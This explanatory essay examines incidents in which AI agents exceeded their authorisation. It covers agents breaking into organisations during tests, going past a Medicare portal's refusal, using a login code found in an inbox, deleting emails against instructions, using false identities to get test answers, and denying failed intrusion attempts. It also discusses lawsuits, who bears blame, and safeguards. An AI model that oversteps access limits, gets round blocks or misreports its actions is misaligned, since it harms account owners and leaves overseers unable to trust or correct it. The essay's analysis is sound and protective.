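Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that Anthropic had misconfigured these evaluations, so the natural people to blame are those who set them up. *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access* (Tom's Guide) mentions a later Anthropic report, in which agents under test filled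 out visa applications on government sites and sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved killing. Anyone may send the police a tip, so sending this one was wrong mainly because it deceived the police and a false tip can put an innocent person under suspicion.

An agent can also go too far inside its own user's accounts. Business Insider reported in September 2026 that an assistant had used a login code it found in its user's inbox. Suppose Helen lets her agent read her email so that it can arrange viewings. It needs a document from her mortgage account, so it asks the bank to send a login code, finds the code in her inbox and signs in. Its permission to read the inbox covered reading the code. But the bank sends codes to check that Helen herself is signing in, and she never said the agent could sign in for her.

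Helen may not mind, in which case only the bank has a complaint. But she would mind if the agent did the same with her pension account. Permission to read email can't sensibly include permission to enter every account that can be reached through it, because most passwords can be reset from an inbox.

### The lawsuits

Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued OpenAI on November 16. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters story, calls this the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. Eight states had sued in October, but mainly over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users. A few days before California sued, the campaign group Public Citizen and other nonprofits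 sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX and asked for a halt to further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety precautions and of creating a public nuisance, a danger or obstruction that affects a whole community. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that this figure counts losses of control the company reported, not confirmed attacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the claims. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has found. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed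 break-ins by their own systems, but other companies' carelessness does not weaken Hugging Face's complaint.

The fines could be small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, they would owe $400,000 together. OpenAI says it is spending more than that, US$500,000 a day, to review its agents' past behaviour. The total would be far higher if every misled customer counted as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests.

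### Excuses

The Medicare agent had a worthy task, since the public has an interest in what its government spends on health. That interest would justify asking the agency for the figures, and perhaps complaining if it refused. It wouldn't justify a break-in by a human researcher, and nobody's safety depended on having the answer that morning. The agents' purpose at Hugging Face was worth even less, because OpenAI was trying to measure whether its models could solve the challenges, and any answers the agents took would have spoiled the measurement.

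Easy access can be a good excuse for someone who reasonably thinks that the owner lets people in, as most readers of a public web page do. The Medicare portal was an old system, and Kwon called the break-in "not super-sophisticated". But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had blocked the agent and that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Once the owner has refused access, weak security doesn't imply permission. Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. They probably should, but that doesn't make the break-in their fault.

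Holding working credentials does not give an agent permission to use them for every purpose. A neighbour who has your key so that she can water the plants may not use it to borrow your car, because you gave it to her for one purpose. Helen's agent is in much the same position with its login code. At Hugging Face, the agents had taken the credentials, so having them gave the agents no permission at all.

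The remaining excuse, that nobody suffered harm, fails because the baker's visitor did no harm either and still wronged the baker. An unauthorised entry also nearly always makes work for the owner, who can't tell a harmless intruder from a dangerous one without investigating. Services Australia rated the incident as low in impact, but its staff worked overnight to check OpenAI's account, and the government set up a taskforce. An intruder could be sure of causing no trouble only if it were certain that nobody would ever find out, and an honest company can't want its intrusions to stay hidden.

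### Who answers for it?

Nobody has settled whether an AI system can deserve blame. Even if it can't, the people responsible for it may have wronged Hugging Face. When a branch falls from your neighbour's tree and breaks your window, you can blame her if she knew the tree was rotten and left it standing, but not if it looked sound.

It therefore matters what OpenAI could have foreseen. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI had called the incident unprecedented. Both could be fair. Perhaps nobody predicted this particular attack, but anyone might have predicted that models with fewer safeguards, set to practise breaking into systems, would break into one they shouldn't.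 OpenAI also had more specific evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

Schneier's comparison with a dog's owner goes further, because in many places an owner must pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone. This seems right for costs. OpenAI chose to run the tests and stood to gain from them, so Hugging Face shouldn't have to pay for the repairs even if OpenAI had taken every precaution. Blame, though, should depend on how careful the company was. If AI systems one day turn out to be capable of wrongdoing, that would add a wrongdoer without excusing the company, just as the people who hired HP's contractors were still to blame.

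Several companies are often involved. In October, the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon an impossible task and often told them "NEVER stop, NEVER give up". The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that the agents tried to hack the website of Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, and used false identities to ask its staff for test answers. Trajectory Labs seems the most responsible, because it gave the instructions and let some of the agents use the internet. Google also bears some responsibility, because the safeguards it had switched on didn't stop the attempts.

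Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this the many-hands problem. They argue that the European Union's AI Act relies on a clear separation between those who make a system and those who use it, and that agents blur these roles. Hacking laws also fit poorly. As Privacy International's *When AI agents act outside their remit* explains, the main British offence requires a person who intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised. A company whose agent unexpectedly gained access had neither the intention nor the knowledge. This leaves a gap unless the law also covers carelessness, and it may be one reason California relied on consumer protection and nuisance law instead.

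Users like Helen are less to blame than developers when the agent does something the users had no reason to expect. But if her agent reports that Joan owes Mr Shaw three months' rent, Helen should ask how it got this information. If she reads on without asking, she is in the same position as a client who accepts a stolen list of phone calls.

### Limiting access to the task

The simplest rule would give an agent only the access its task requires, and only until the task is finished. Helen's agent would get a calendar and a way to send emails about the flat, but not her whole inbox. It would never see a login code, so it couldn't use one. Because the rule limits what the agent can open, it works even if the agent ignores instructions.

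This rule reduces usefulness the most. According to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*, agents without access to things like a calendar or credit card are "little more than a glorified chatbot". Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) makes a similar point about OpenClaw, a popular assistant that is most useful when it can access its user's entire digital life. People want assistants that notice things they didn't ask about, and nobody can say in advance which documents that will require. The rule therefore makes a general assistant much less appealing, though it has little effect on a narrow task such as checking a reference.

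Ending an agent's access also has to include deleting the data it copied. The AI Incident Database lists a case from August 2026 in which the Instinct assistant kept acting on saved email data after Claire Vo withdrew its access to her Google account.

### Treating a refusal as an answer

Under a second rule, an agent that meets a refusal would stop and say so. The Medicare agent would then have reported that it couldn't get the figures. But telling an agent to stop isn't always enough. Two of xAI's Grok Bot agents made 31 failed attempts in five days to get into apps on staff accounts at the security firm NewCore, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. One employee had told the bot four times not to act on its own, and the next morning it tried every app it had ever been connected to.

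The difficulty is that many apparent refusals are only faults. A page times out, or a form rejects a date in the wrong format, and an agent that gave up each time would be useless. It can reasonably try again, or ask Mr Shaw for a new link, as long as it doesn't look for a way around him. Some tasks will then go unfinished, and whoever sets them has to accept that.

### Asking before going further

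An agent could also ask before using any account or system that its task didn't mention. Helen would then decide whether it may use the login code, but only Mr Shaw could let it into his folder.

An AI agent can lose an instruction to ask before acting. Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, told OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she agreed, but it deleted hundreds. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she explains that her inbox was so large that the agent compressed its record of the session and lost the instruction. Software that blocks the action until the user approves it is safer than an instruction alone.

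This rule interrupts users. If Helen's agent asked her 40 questions a day and each took 30 seconds, she would lose 20 minutes. She would probably start approving requests without reading them, and she might turn the questions off. Claude asks before it sends an email by default, but users can let it send without approval, according to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*. If the agent asked only when it was about to enter somewhere new, there would be few enough questions to read.

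### Reporting what the agent saw

When an agent has entered somewhere it shouldn't, the owner needs to know, especially if they haven't noticed. According to Information Age, Kwon said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts, and that it had learned it is "better to inform even with partial information". In September the company published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it promises to be open even when their significance is uncertain, according to Hindustan Times.

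This rule limits agents only a little, but early reports will include false alarms, and owners will spend time checking them. A report can also spread what the agent saw. Mr Shaw needs to know that the agent opened Joan's file, but Helen doesn't need to know what was in it. The report also can't rely on the agent's own account, because NewCore found that Grok Bot denied what it had done and had no record of the 31 attempts. A separate program should therefore keep the log.
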